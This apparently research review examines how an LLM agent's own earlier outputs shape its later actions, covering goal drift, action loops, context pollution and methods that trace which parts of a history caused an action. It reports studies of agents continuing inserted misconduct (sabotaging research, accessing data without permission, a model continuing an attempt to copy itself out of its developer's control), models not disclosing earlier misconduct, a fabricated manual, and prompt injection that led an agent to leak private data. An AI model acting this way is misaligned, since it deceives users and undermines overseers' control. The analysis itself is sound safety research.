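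In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage at every turn as three formal bullet points within a word limit, while new requests pushed it to be more conversational or add a personal anecdote. In the other, the model played a customer with a fixed aim, such as exchanging a keyboard, talking to a shop's or airline's AI agent. The tested models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B. Over eight to ten turns, divergence fluctuated around a different level for each model, without continuing to rise.

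To estimate this level for the rewriting task, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t$$

The divergence stops changing on average at $-a/b$. For Llama-3.1-8B, $a$ was 29.2 and $b$ was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4. The paper interprets a negative $b$ as a sign of a restoring force that pulls the model back towards its usual level. But $b$ would also be negative, and close to −1, if each turn's divergence were an independent random draw around a fixed average. Without reminders, the estimates of $b$ for the three models in the analysis were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. So the data give no sign that one turn's departure carries over and enlarges the next, which supports the main claim, but they are weak evidence of a restoring force. Eight turns also give only seven changes to fit.

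Reminders of the goal helped somewhat. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had a limit of 130 words but wrote 170 and 160 at the second and third turns. After the researchers restated the rules, it wrote 125. Among the simulated customers, two reminders lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised another model's rating of their behaviour from about 2.8 to about 3.4 out of 5. But the estimated stable level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B on the rewriting task, contrary to the paper's statement that the levels consistently shifted downwards.

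The measure can also miss the influence of earlier outputs, because GPT-4.1 reads the same history as the tested model, including that model's earlier outputs. If a drifted history pulled both models away from the goal equally, the divergence between them would stay low. A stable level can also be poor, as the ratings of 2.8 suggest.

The results of *Drift No More?* don't really conflict with the stock-trading experiments. The paper's conversations were much shorter than the 16 quarters after which GPT-4o-mini drifted substantially, and newer models kept their trading goal for 30 quarters when they had written the whole history themselves. In the trading experiments, models drifted mainly when the history showed sustained pursuit of another goal, which was absent from the conversations in *Drift No More?*.

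### Repeating old actions

More simply, an agent's past actions can also outweigh an instruction when the agent keeps repeating them. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon Blue. Once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, even though the system prompt had told it to explore. A passage reprinted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) explains that the software kept the agent's actions in the context, replaced them with a summary every 100 turns, and kept the summaries too, so much of what the agent read was a record of its own earlier play.

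The Gemini report calls this observation anecdotal. Nobody removed the old actions from the agent's context to see whether the repetition stopped, and an agent stuck in a maze has reasons to retry actions regardless of what its context contains.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, ran a similar experiment on a different agent, and the result suggests the opposite. They define a loop as a tool call that exactly repeats an earlier one and gets back the same result, so the agent learns nothing. They took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B's work on CodeGym, a set of tasks that need many tool calls, and sampled the next action with and without the record of the latest call. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it.

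The record of an action mostly prevents an immediate repeat, because it shows the agent that the step is done. This helps explain why summarising the history makes loops more common. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, in 57.3% when the software summarised anything over about 4,000 tokens, and in 64.7% when that limit was halved. With full histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least of the three Gemini models tested, but its rate nearly tripled in runs where the history was summarised.

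Forgetting can't fully explain the loops, since more than a quarter of Qwen3-8B's runs looped with nothing missing from the context. Even with summarising on, a quarter of runs repeated a call that was still in the context verbatim. An agent may fail to notice the earlier call, or it may see the call and copy it. In the paper's example, an agent had to mark each server it visited but forgot to mark one. Each time it asked for the next unvisited server, the search returned that server again, so the loop came as much from the missing step as from the history.

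The Pokémon agent may have repeated itself for a different reason. An agent can use one recent record to see what it has finished, but it may treat thousands of old actions more like examples to imitate. *DeLoop* doesn't test this, because its contexts were far shorter than 100,000 tokens.

Runs with loops fail more often, but hard tasks could well produce both the loops and the failures. Averaged over six models with summarising on, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. Chen, Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the first new action it had taken after a loop over the repeated one. The share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate only rose from 25.1% to 25.9%, so repetition in this model seems to have been mostly a symptom of being stuck. In Qwen3-32B, the same kind of training cut loops from 38.5% to 12.9% and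 raised success from 37.7% to 44.8%, so loops may have caused some of that model's failures.

### Carrying on with misconduct

The influence of past actions is most worrying when those actions were seriously wrong. An agent that would never start to sabotage a project might still carry on if its context showed that it had already begun. According to Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, Anthropic saw something like this in 2025. Once Claude Opus 4 believed that it had started trying to copy itself out of the company's control, it would generally continue. Anthropic described this as deferring too much to a user who was, in effect, a past instance of the model.

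Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested the idea more widely, using 500 artificial transcripts in which an AI agent did something clearly unacceptable, such as sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. They cut off each transcript late in the misconduct and presented it to a model as its own work. Another model then judged whether the next response continued the misconduct and whether it openly acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong.

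Recent models declined to continue in most cases, while older ones continued much more often. A model's release date predicted the result better than its size did. Most of the models that stopped did not tell the user that anything was wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 did so most often, but still only about half the time. A user who saw only the new response might therefore never learn of the earlier actions.

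Newer models may have done well because they are more inclined to return to acceptable behaviour, or because they are better at recognising that the earlier actions broke the rules. But some may have stopped only because they noticed that the earlier turns had been inserted or suspected a test.

To know how much the history contributes, we also need to know how often the same models would start such misconduct when their history contains none. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 worked as research assistants in an AI company, with chances to sabotage safety research. The study found no sabotage, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused tasks openly. In the other test, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes continued earlier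 misconduct.

That contrast fits the idea that a record of misconduct makes further misconduct more likely, but the two tests used different scenarios and graders. A fair comparison would stop one scenario at the same point each time and give the model either the record of misconduct or an equally long record of proper behavior. Both versions would also need the same files and permissions, because a model that had already obtained forbidden access would otherwise have opportunities that the other lacked.

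## When do earlier responses help, and when do they mislead?

An engineer might delete a model's earlier outputs to keep them from spreading errors or pulling the model away from its goal, but this can also remove information the model needs. A response that contains a false claim may also contain the code that the user now wants to change, or the only record that a step is finished.

### Real conversations without the assistant's replies

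Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, measured how reducing the conversation history affects a model's replies in ordinary chats. They took several hundred real conversations, mostly technical and five to ten exchanges long, from the public collections WildChat and ShareLM. Four models (Qwen3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1) answered every user message after the first, once with the full history and once with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 then judged whether each reduced-history reply was better than, worse than or tied with the full-history reply, on both quality and staying on topic.

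| What the model read besides the new message | Replies compared with those from the full history |
| --- | --- |
| The user's earlier messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
| The previous exchange only | Often as good |
| The user's earlier messages only | Slightly lower quality, equally on topic |
| Nothing | Much worse |

In these chats, the assistant's replies added little once the model could see the user's messages, partly because many messages don't depend on the history. GPT-5 classed 36.4% of them as self-contained, such as a request for a Wes Anderson film after a request for a Christopher Nolan one. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback on an earlier reply ("Make it shorter"), and 33.1% referred back to the conversation without specific feedback ("The second one is wrong").

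Omitting the model's earlier replies made little difference for self-contained messages. For follow-ups, responses written without them still won roughly 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. Many follow-ups can be answered from the user's messages alone. For example, one user listed all their disk drives in the first message and later asked for a storage plan that put redundancy first. Other follow-ups depend on an earlier reply, such as a request to fix "the second one" in a list the model wrote.

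In this main test, the earlier replies came from the original chats, not from the model being tested. In WildChat, those chats were with GPT-4 models. Huang and colleagues also ran a version that fed each model's own replies back to it. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still did better with the replies than without. GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek-trained model did better without their own replies, although the original replies had, if anything, helped them. A likely reason is that GPT-4's answers were better to build on than those of much smaller models. Testing whether it also matters who wrote the replies would require replies of equal quality from both sources.

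Summaries of earlier replies often worked better than the full text because they gave the model less to repeat. In one chat about training neural networks, the user's second question was why a method divides by a certain term, and the third was whether this would slow learning if the data changed. With the full history, the model wrote 11,153 characters that mostly answered the second question again. With summaries, it wrote 3,754 characters and answered the third. Across the four models, summaries cut the median reply length by about a quarter. The tested model wrote the summaries itself, so the result supports shortening the record of its earlier replies, but not removing it.

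### What the judge could see

GPT-5's verdicts depended on how much of the conversation it read. When it read all of it, it preferred the replies written with the full history for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2. When it read only the user's messages, it rated the replies written without the assistant's earlier replies at least as highly for all four models. Huang and colleagues suggest that seeing the earlier replies may bias the judge towards the full-history version. But hiding them could create the opposite bias. For example, if the model is correcting an item in an earlier list, the judge needs to see that list to tell whether it corrected the right one.

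One of the researchers scored 60 comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-5, the judge, on quality in 54. Still, GPT-5 sometimes gave high marks to doubtful replies. One user asked how to call a function inside another function in Python, then wrote "Reflect on your response". With the full history, the Qwen3 model mostly repeated its tutorial and scored 3 out of 10. Without its earlier reply, it had nothing to reflect on, but it wrote general remarks about nested functions, phrased as a reflection, and scored 7.

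A length limit may also have affected the results. The researchers capped Qwen3-4B's replies at 1,024 tokens, including reasoning, and according to the judge, some answers stopped mid-sentence. If the model writes longer replies when it has the full history, the limit would have cut off more replies in that condition.

### Answering before the question is complete

Answers to arithmetic problems are either right or wrong, so scoring them doesn't require a judge. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split ordinary test questions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, then explains in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions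 the melting will probably give three hours, and then have to correct this to five.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the instructions arrived in pieces over several messages. On the arithmetic problems, GPT-4.1 fell from 92% to 71% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 90% to 64%. Thinking models also did worse, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 96% to 67%. When all the pieces came in a single message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the questions lost little information. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

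Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the drop to premature answers. The models guessed at missing details, proposed complete solutions, and then relied too heavily on those solutions when new information arrived. They also paid too little attention to messages in the middle of the conversation. Two remedies help separate these causes. The user either repeated all the instructions in a final message or repeated all the instructions so far in every message. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

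| How the instructions arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original question | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One more piece per message, with the earlier ones repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The most useful comparison is between the second and fourth rows. In both, the last message contains every instruction, but in the fourth row a conversation comes before it. With that conversation, GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower and GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. The harm is probably larger than these drops, because the models in the fourth row also had earlier chances to answer correctly. Some of the loss may come from the user's scattered messages, which were in the context along with the model's attempts.

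Success also became less predictable. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and used the 90th percentile of the scores to measure how well a model could do. This fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. With the randomness settings for both the model and the simulated user at zero, the gap was still about 30 points, compared with 3 to 7 points for single messages. Models can still vary slightly at that setting, and Laban and Hayashi attribute the gap to small differences in early replies that lead to very different conversations.

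Performance didn't drop on a translation task in which each message added two sentences of a German document. New sentences don't make the earlier translations wrong, whereas learning that snowballs melt changes the whole answer. So an early answer seems to do the most harm when later information should overturn it.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the drop in performance comes from a gap between what users intend and what models understand, not from a fault in the models. They report a method that significantly reduces the drop. The gap could well explain why models guess wrongly at the start, but it explains less well why GPT-4o still did worse after the user had restated everything.

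Huang and colleagues ran 103 of the split arithmetic problems with and without the model's own earlier replies and found that keeping the replies could lower accuracy. In one problem, the user says John starts with an 80-foot tree. Qwen3-4B assumed that the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated its volume. It built on that volume in its next four replies and concluded that John earns $97.80 from selling planks. Without its earlier replies, it gave the correct answer of $96.

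GPT-5.2 made a different kind of mistake on a problem about how much tea there was at a party. It correctly counted what four students drank, but when told that another 16 had drunk some too, it counted only the new group. It got the answer right when its earlier replies were deleted. However, these problems favor deletion, because the user's messages contain every fact the model needs and earlier replies could at most save it some work.

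### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors, fabrications and stylistic habits that carry over from earlier responses into later ones. To estimate how common it is, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 review conversations in which a model had read its full history, and flag replies that earlier ones had clearly harmed. Haiku flagged 104 of 729 replies (14%). The problems fell into five categories: faulty code, misapplied formulas, false claims, verbose reasoning, and continuing an old task instead of the new one.

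In one example, GPT-5.2 wrote code for an Android chart and invented the addresses for loading parts of a charting library. The user replied with the correct function names. GPT-5.2 wrote "You're right" and adopted the names, but kept the invented addresses. Without its earlier reply in the context, it wrote the correct addresses.

Reading a transcript can't establish that an earlier response caused a later error, so Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier responses with filler of equal length and generated new responses for 96 of the flagged turns. None of the new responses showed pollution.

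Keeping the length equal mattered because long contexts can cause errors whatever they contain. Chroma's *Context Rot*, a 2025 report from a database software company, found that 18 models became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. If length alone had caused the flagged errors, many of them should still have occurred with the filler.

The researchers chose these turns because the annotator had flagged them, so some improvement was likely in any retest. Some flags were probably mistakes, and some errors would have disappeared on a second try with the same history. But these effects can't explain a fall to zero. Even if the flags had landed at random on 14% of replies, a new set of 96 would be expected to have about 14, and the chance of none would be less than one in a million.

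A more serious problem is that the measure itself could produce the zero. The annotator had to identify the earlier turn that each error came from. If it saw filler in place of the earlier responses, it couldn't find a source, even when the new reply repeated the old mistake exactly. Marking the new replies only as right or wrong would avoid this.

Filler also removes anything useful in the earlier responses. Suppose it prevented all 104 flagged errors but spoiled one in five of the other 625 replies, because the model could no longer see the code or list the user was asking about. The filler would then cause 125 new failures, more than it prevented. The retest couldn't have detected these because it included only flagged turns. A better experiment would rerun all 729 turns several times with each version of the history and compare the error rates.

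Tests with known answers give firmer evidence that earlier failed attempts mislead models. *Contextual Drag* reports that these attempts lowered performance by 10% to 20% across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks.

Because some responses help and others mislead, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether to keep the assistant's side of the history. With the classifier, GPT-5.2 processed 38% fewer tokens, and its replies were at least as good as those from the full history on 92% of turns. Ties inflate the 92% figure, since they count as successes and should occur on every turn where the classifier keeps the full history. The classifier was also fairly poor at predicting when the judge would prefer the full history, with an F1 score of 0.61 (a perfect classifier would score 1).

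### From chats to agents

These results may not carry over to agents. A chat user supplies new information in most messages, whereas an agent may get one instruction and then make hundreds of tool calls. If the software kept only the user's messages, the agent in the rates.py run would read that the March total was wrong and start again by listing the files, even though it had already edited one of them.

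The agent might still work out what had happened by inspecting rates.py. But some actions, such as a fix it tried and then reversed, leave no trace it can find later. In the experiment on loops, Qwen3-8B was much more likely to repeat its latest tool call when the record of that call was missing.

Summaries may also work less well for agents. In the chats, each reply had its own summary and the user's messages stayed intact, so the model could see that it had dealt with every earlier request. Software for agents often merges many steps into one summary, which can omit finished calls. This could be why summaries improved chat replies but made loops more common in Qwen3-8B's runs.

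*The Complexity Trap* (2025) compares two ways of shortening an agent's history. One hides old tool results but keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions. The other has a language model summarise older turns. Hiding the tool results was as efficient as summarising, so condensing the agent's own words had no clear overall benefit. The comparison can't show how much the agent needed its earlier words, because neither method removed them while keeping the tool results.

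An experiment that did so should treat reasoning and tool calls separately. A tool call records something the agent did, which remains true whatever the agent learns later. Reasoning can include guesses, such as "rates.py is the cause", that the next log line could disprove. The snowball and translation results suggest that keeping these guesses is more dangerous than keeping tool calls. How much of the past an agent needs also depends on the task. In the running total task, Gemma did better with a short window because it needed only the latest total.

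### Stored memory

An agent's outputs can also affect later runs if the software stores them and retrieves them for similar tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) examines "experience-following", an agent's tendency to produce a similar output when a new task resembles a stored one. This saves work if the stored output was good. If it contained an error, the agent may repeat the error on the new task, and storing that result adds another bad example to memory.

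Some stored examples also look relevant but are poor guides. The paper proposes deleting records that the agent rarely retrieves or that have led to poor results when used as examples. This rule depends on accurate scores. It would probably have kept the memories behind the unauthorised refund, because the refunds in those memories had earned high scores.

Deleting a bad memory may not be enough if the agent also stores general rules drawn from its runs. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. For example, an agent might conclude from one run that wrong totals usually come from rates.py. In later runs it looks there first, finds something to edit, and draws the same rule again. If an engineer deletes the original rule, the agent can derive it again from the runs that the rule shaped.

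Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, stores only what happened in each run and how it turned out. The agent works out new guidance from these records for each task. Of the memory designs they compared, it had the highest overall success rate on new tasks and used the fewest model calls on average.

The stored runs still contain the agent's own actions, so the improvement didn't come from removing all of its earlier output. It may have come from discarding the agent's old conclusions, or from writing guidance to fit the task at hand. Testing a design that keeps the old rules but rewrites them for each new task could help show which. If that design did equally well, the fit to the task would be the likelier explanation.

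## Which part of the history made a given action likely?

After something goes wrong, an engineer often has only a finished transcript containing one puzzling action, such as the edit to rates.py. Several methods keep the transcript and the action fixed and score each part of the transcript by how much it raised the action's probability. These methods don't rerun the agent, so they are safe and take little compute, but they can't show how the run would have ended if the agent had acted differently.

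They work because a language model can assign probabilities to text that it isn't generating. The software gives the model a history followed by the action, and reads off the probability of each token in the action given everything before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole action. It is usually tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm.

### Revealing the history one piece at a time

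Qian and colleagues divide the record into components $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, each holding one observation or one of the agent's outputs. They show the model the first component and score the action, then show it the first two and score the action again, and so on. With $a_T$ for the action they want to explain, the score after component $i$ is

$$\psi_i = \log p(a_T \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i)$$

and the component's temporal gain is the change it makes when it first appears:

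$$g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}$$

Here is the calculation for the rates.py run, with invented probabilities. The example leaves out the agent's first command, which only listed the files.

| What the model has just read | Source | Probability of the edit | $\psi$ | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | | 0.05 | −3.00 | |
| The request to fix the total | Instruction | 0.30 | −1.20 | 1.79 |
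| The list of files | Observation | 0.32 | −1.14 | 0.06 |
| The claim that rates.py is the cause | Own output | 0.72 | −0.33 | 0.81 |
| The log line | Observation | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.11 |

The gains telescope. Each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last survive:

$$\sum_i g_i = \psi_4 - \psi_0 = \log\frac{0.80}{0.05} = 2.77$$

The total is therefore the same whatever order the components come in, but each component's share depends on the order. Suppose we reveal the log line before the claim, and the edit's probability is 0.40 after the log line. The log line's gain then doubles to 0.22, and the claim's falls to 0.69.

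Qian and colleagues assign credit in the order in which things happened, because they think attribution to an agent's history should respect the causal order of its steps. This helps show what the agent added to its instructions, since the instruction has already received its credit when the agent's claim appears. But a component gets no credit for making a later one more persuasive. For example, the log line looks more incriminating after the agent's claim, but the log line gets all the credit for that effect.

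The exact wording of the action also affects the scores. Suppose an agent cancels a booking with a six-character code made of letters and digits. There are about 2.2 billion such codes, so until the model has read the right one, having to guess it lowers the action's log-probability by about 21.5. The first component that contains the code will gain roughly that much, twelve times the instruction's gain in the table, even if that component had nothing to do with the decision to cancel.

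### From components to sentences

Once a component stands out, Qian and colleagues score the sentences inside it. They cut the history off at the end of that component, which I'll write as $C_{\le i}$, and compute two numbers for each sentence $s$:

$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid C_{\le i}) - \log p(a_T \mid C_{\le i} \setminus s)$$

$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid s) - \log p(a_T \mid C_{\le i})$$

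The drop measures how necessary the sentence is, and the hold how sufficient. When we add them to get the sentence's score, the terms for the full history cancel:

$$\text{Drop}(s) + \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid s) - \log p(a_T \mid C_{\le i} \setminus s)$$

Suppose the agent's message in the rates.py run had two sentences, and the edit had a probability of 0.72 after the whole message. For each sentence, the method compares a history that contains only that sentence with one that lacks only that sentence.

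| Sentence | Probability without it | Probability with nothing else | Drop | Hold | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rates.py is the cause. | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.75 | −1.28 | −0.53 |
| I'll run the report with logging on. | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.03 | −2.48 | −2.46 |

Both scores are negative, but only their order matters, and the claim ranks first. Cutting off the history also means the claim would keep its high score even if the agent repeated it later in the run.

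Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight trajectories from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. (The unauthorised refund isn't one of them. It is an illustration of the kind of case they have in mind.)

| What the agent did | Component with the highest score |
| --- | --- |
| Recommended a $1,000 chair, despite instructions to be frugal | The user's report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself |
| Answered two questions from a document | The user's questions |
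| Invented a training manual after its searches failed | The user's request |
| Sent private data to an outsider | An email containing an attacker's instructions |
| Gave a wrong answer, "Belarus", to a research question | The first search results |
| Added up the costs in a file | The file's contents |
| Moved a delivery indoors because of a storm | The agent's own memory step, which recorded the storm |
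| Recommended gentle exercise for an injured knee | The agent's own earlier reply |

The top component came from the user in three cases, from a tool in three, and from one of the agent's own steps in two. We can't use these counts to estimate how often each source matters, because the researchers designed seven of the eight cases to show particular behaviours.

The knee case is the most relevant here. The user told the agent, which was playing a tough fitness coach, about a knee injury from squats. The agent replied with a gentler plan and kept to it when the user later asked to train legs again. Its earlier reply scored higher than the user's report of the injury, although the report came first. The reply may have added a decision that the report left open. But the later advice probably also reused some of the reply's wording, which would raise the score in the same way as the booking code.

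The manual case shows a practical use for the scores. The agent said it had found "alternative sources", but the score pointed to details in the user's request, which suggests that the agent had made up the manual from those details.

To compare sentence-level methods, five people marked the sentences that seemed most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The top sentence by drop and hold was one of these 94% of the time, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out and another method, ContextCite. These percentages match 15 and 13 correct out of 16, so the gap is probably two cases. A method can also score well by choosing the sentences a careful reader would choose, even if the model didn't use them.

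### Fitted models, attention and gradients

Leave-one-out needs a separate calculation for every sentence, which is slow for a long history. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead delete random sets of sentences, usually about half of them at a time, and record how the response's probability changes. They then fit a linear model to the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

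Here $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ stayed in and 0 if it didn't, $f(v)$ is the probability of the response, and the weight $w_j$ is the sentence's score. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, which lets the method work with little data. In one example, 32 versions of a 98-sentence text, each with a random set of sentences removed, were enough.

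Fitting the same kind of model to the eight invented probabilities for the rates.py run, without pushing any weights to zero, gives weights of 1.15 for the instruction, 0.61 for the observations and 2.53 for the agent's own outputs. But the model predicts a probability of 0.21 for the instruction alone, when the true figure is 0.30, and 0.86 for all three parts together, when the true figure is 0.80. In a linear model, each part adds the same amount whatever else is present, so the model can't represent an instruction that matters less once the agent has restated it.

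ContextCite, with 32 deletions, matched or beat leave-one-out, attention and gradient scores on question answering and summarising tasks with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. But it was designed for documents rather than agents. When it explains a sentence partway through a response, it leaves the earlier part of the response in place and gives it no score. So if a model invents a fact to support its own first answer, ContextCite can't show that the answer contributed. An investigator who wants to score an agent's earlier turns has to enter them as sources.

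A language model processes each token using many small components called attention heads. Each head spreads a fixed amount of weight over the earlier tokens, which determines how much information it takes from each. These weights, called attention scores, are an unreliable measure of how much each token influenced the output. In the ContextCite tests, averaging them over all heads worked almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but badly for Phi-3-mini. One problem is that heads do different jobs, and many of them attend to tokens that have little to do with the answer.

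*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) learns how much weight to give each attention head when estimating which parts of the context influenced a response. Its method, AT2, deletes random parts of the context in a set of training examples and chooses a coefficient for each head so that the weighted attention predicts the effects of the deletions. It can then score a new response without any deletions. AT2 was about as accurate as methods that make many deletions for every example, and it used several times less compute. The paper also uses AT2 to trace a model's final answer to sentences in its own reasoning. This scores the model's own words, but it compares the reasoning sentences only with each other, not with the user's question.

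Gradient scores measure how much the action's log-probability would change if the numbers representing a token changed very slightly. One backward pass scores every token. But the effect of a tiny change can differ from the effect of deleting the token, and the calculation needs a lot of memory. Qian and colleagues ran out of memory on some of their longer trajectories.

The simplest alternative is to give the transcript to another language model and ask which part explains the action. Asking the agent itself is risky because an agent that has fallen for an attack may invent a justification for what it did, as He and colleagues point out.

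| Method | What the investigator needs |
| --- | --- |
| Temporal gain, leave-one-out, ContextCite | The probability a model gives to a fixed piece of text |
| Attention scores | The attention weights inside the model |
| Gradient scores | The model itself, with enough memory for a backward pass |
| Asking another model | The transcript |

Companies that sell access to their models often provide none of the first three, so investigators use a small open model in place of the agent's own. The scores then measure how the substitute reacts to the transcript. The substitute also can't read reasoning that the company has encrypted, so on the newest commercial models, a large part of the agent's own output gets no score.

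### Following a claim back to its source

An agent's own messages can also get credit for an action that should go to something earlier in the transcript. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) calls this provenance collapse. After an agent summarises a tool result, it may work from the summary, and a method that scores the whole transcript at once tends to credit the summary and miss the tool result it came from.

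In the paper's example, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. Four turns earlier, the agent had concluded that the customer was eligible, based on the health problem the customer had just described and an insurance entry in a much older tool result. One-pass scoring gave the most credit to the message just before the agent's statement, although that message confirmed the cancellation and didn't mention insurance.

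Tokengeist repeats the scoring. It finds the three earlier turns with the highest scores for a statement, then does the same for each of those turns. When it reaches a tool result, it moves to the call that produced it and continues from there. It stops at messages from the user or the system, or after eight rounds. Across four open models, one-pass scoring found 11% to 38% of the original sources, and repeated scoring found 82% to 94%. Repeated scoring returns more turns, which makes it easier to include the right ones, but it also scored 23 to 44 points higher on a measure that penalises false links when used with the two best attention-based methods. OpenAI models produced the reference answers, and people checked some of them.

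One-pass scoring overstates the influence of an agent's own outputs when they only relay something, while repeated scoring can understate it because a completed trace always ends with the user or the system. If the agent blamed rates.py for no good reason, Tokengeist would still trace the claim back to the user's request. The trace would correctly show which messages came before the claim, but not that the agent had added something none of them contained.

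### The user's task or the retrieved text

Defences against planted commands test only whether a tool call follows from the user's task or from the retrieved text. AttriGuard, the defence by He and colleagues, reruns the step with the observations rewritten to keep their facts but no longer direct the agent. If the agent still makes essentially the same tool call, AttriGuard treats the call as supported by the user's task. If the call disappears or changes substantially, the observations were probably driving it. AttriGuard keeps the agent's original earlier steps in place so that the second run doesn't diverge for unrelated reasons.

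Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use leave-one-out scores instead. For a proposed action $Y$ and a part $X$ of the context $C$, the score is

$$\bar\Delta_X = \frac{\log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)}{|Y|}$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of tokens in the action. A small substitute model computes this for the user's request and for each tool result. CausalArmor treats a tool result as suspicious if its score is higher than the request's, or within a chosen margin of it. In tests on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents under attack, the request usually had the highest score in ordinary runs. When an attack succeeded, the request's score collapsed and the attacker's text had by far the highest.

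Both tests compare two sources, neither of which is the agent's own outputs. In the rates.py run, AttriGuard would find that the agent still makes the edit in the second run, because the log line never told the agent to do anything. That is the right result for a security tool, since there was no attack. But the agent would also still make the edit if its own unsupported claim were the main cause, because that claim stays in the history during the second run.

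CausalArmor's test could produce a false alarm. Using the earlier probabilities, and before dividing by length, the user's request scores $\log(0.80/0.75) = 0.06$ and the observations together score $\log(0.80/0.70) = 0.13$. The test would flag the observations because their score is higher than the request's. The agent's own outputs would have scored $\log(0.80/0.40) = 0.69$, about five times as much as the observations, but the test doesn't compute that score.

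Kim and colleagues recognise that an agent may propose the same action again if their software, CausalArmor, removes an attacker's command but leaves the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it. CausalArmor therefore also hides the agent's later reasoning when the test flags a tool result.

### How well do the scores match people's judgements?

The benchmark by Chen and colleagues, published in August 2026, tests temporal gain and leave-one-out on 1,351 agent trajectories with labelled root causes. Temporal gain ranked the labelled cause first in 37% of trajectories and leave-one-out in 54%. Temporal gain did better on actions that served the user's task but worse on unsafe actions and refusals.

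| Behaviour | Labelled cause | Trajectories | Temporal gain | Leave-one-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe action | Immediately before | 189 | 41% | 85% |
| Unsafe action | Further back | 342 | 30% | 37% |
| Refusal of an unsafe request | Immediately before | 205 | 18% | 95% |
| Refusal of an unsafe request | Further back | 204 | 13% | 45% |

Leave-one-out is very good at finding a cause immediately before the action, but much worse at finding an earlier one, which the agent's later steps may have restated.

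Temporal gain does surprisingly badly on refusals, even when the cause comes right before them. The scores suggest that the cause usually ranked second in these cases. The average of one divided by the cause's rank was 0.55, close to the 0.59 it would have been if the cause had ranked second every time it wasn't first. Something else probably ranked first. It may have been the opening messages, because they establish the language, format and topic, which makes almost any sensible action more likely.

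For some of the unsafe actions, the annotators also marked the steps through which the agent carried them out, such as opening a file before sending it to someone. Leave-one-out ranked 64% to 90% of these steps among its top three components, depending on where the trajectories came from, compared with 26% to 66% for temporal gain. This fits the idea that an agent's recent steps have a strong direct effect on what it does next. But the benchmark scores each tool call together with its result, so the effect could come from either.

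The labels also limit the benchmark, because nobody removed the supposed cause to see whether the action changed. A method that correctly detected that the agent's own plan raised the action's probability the most would score lower if the label named the user's request. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some trajectories have other plausible explanations. They also don't name the model that computed the probabilities, so it is unclear whether they used the agents' own models or a substitute.

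### Asking about one aspect of an action

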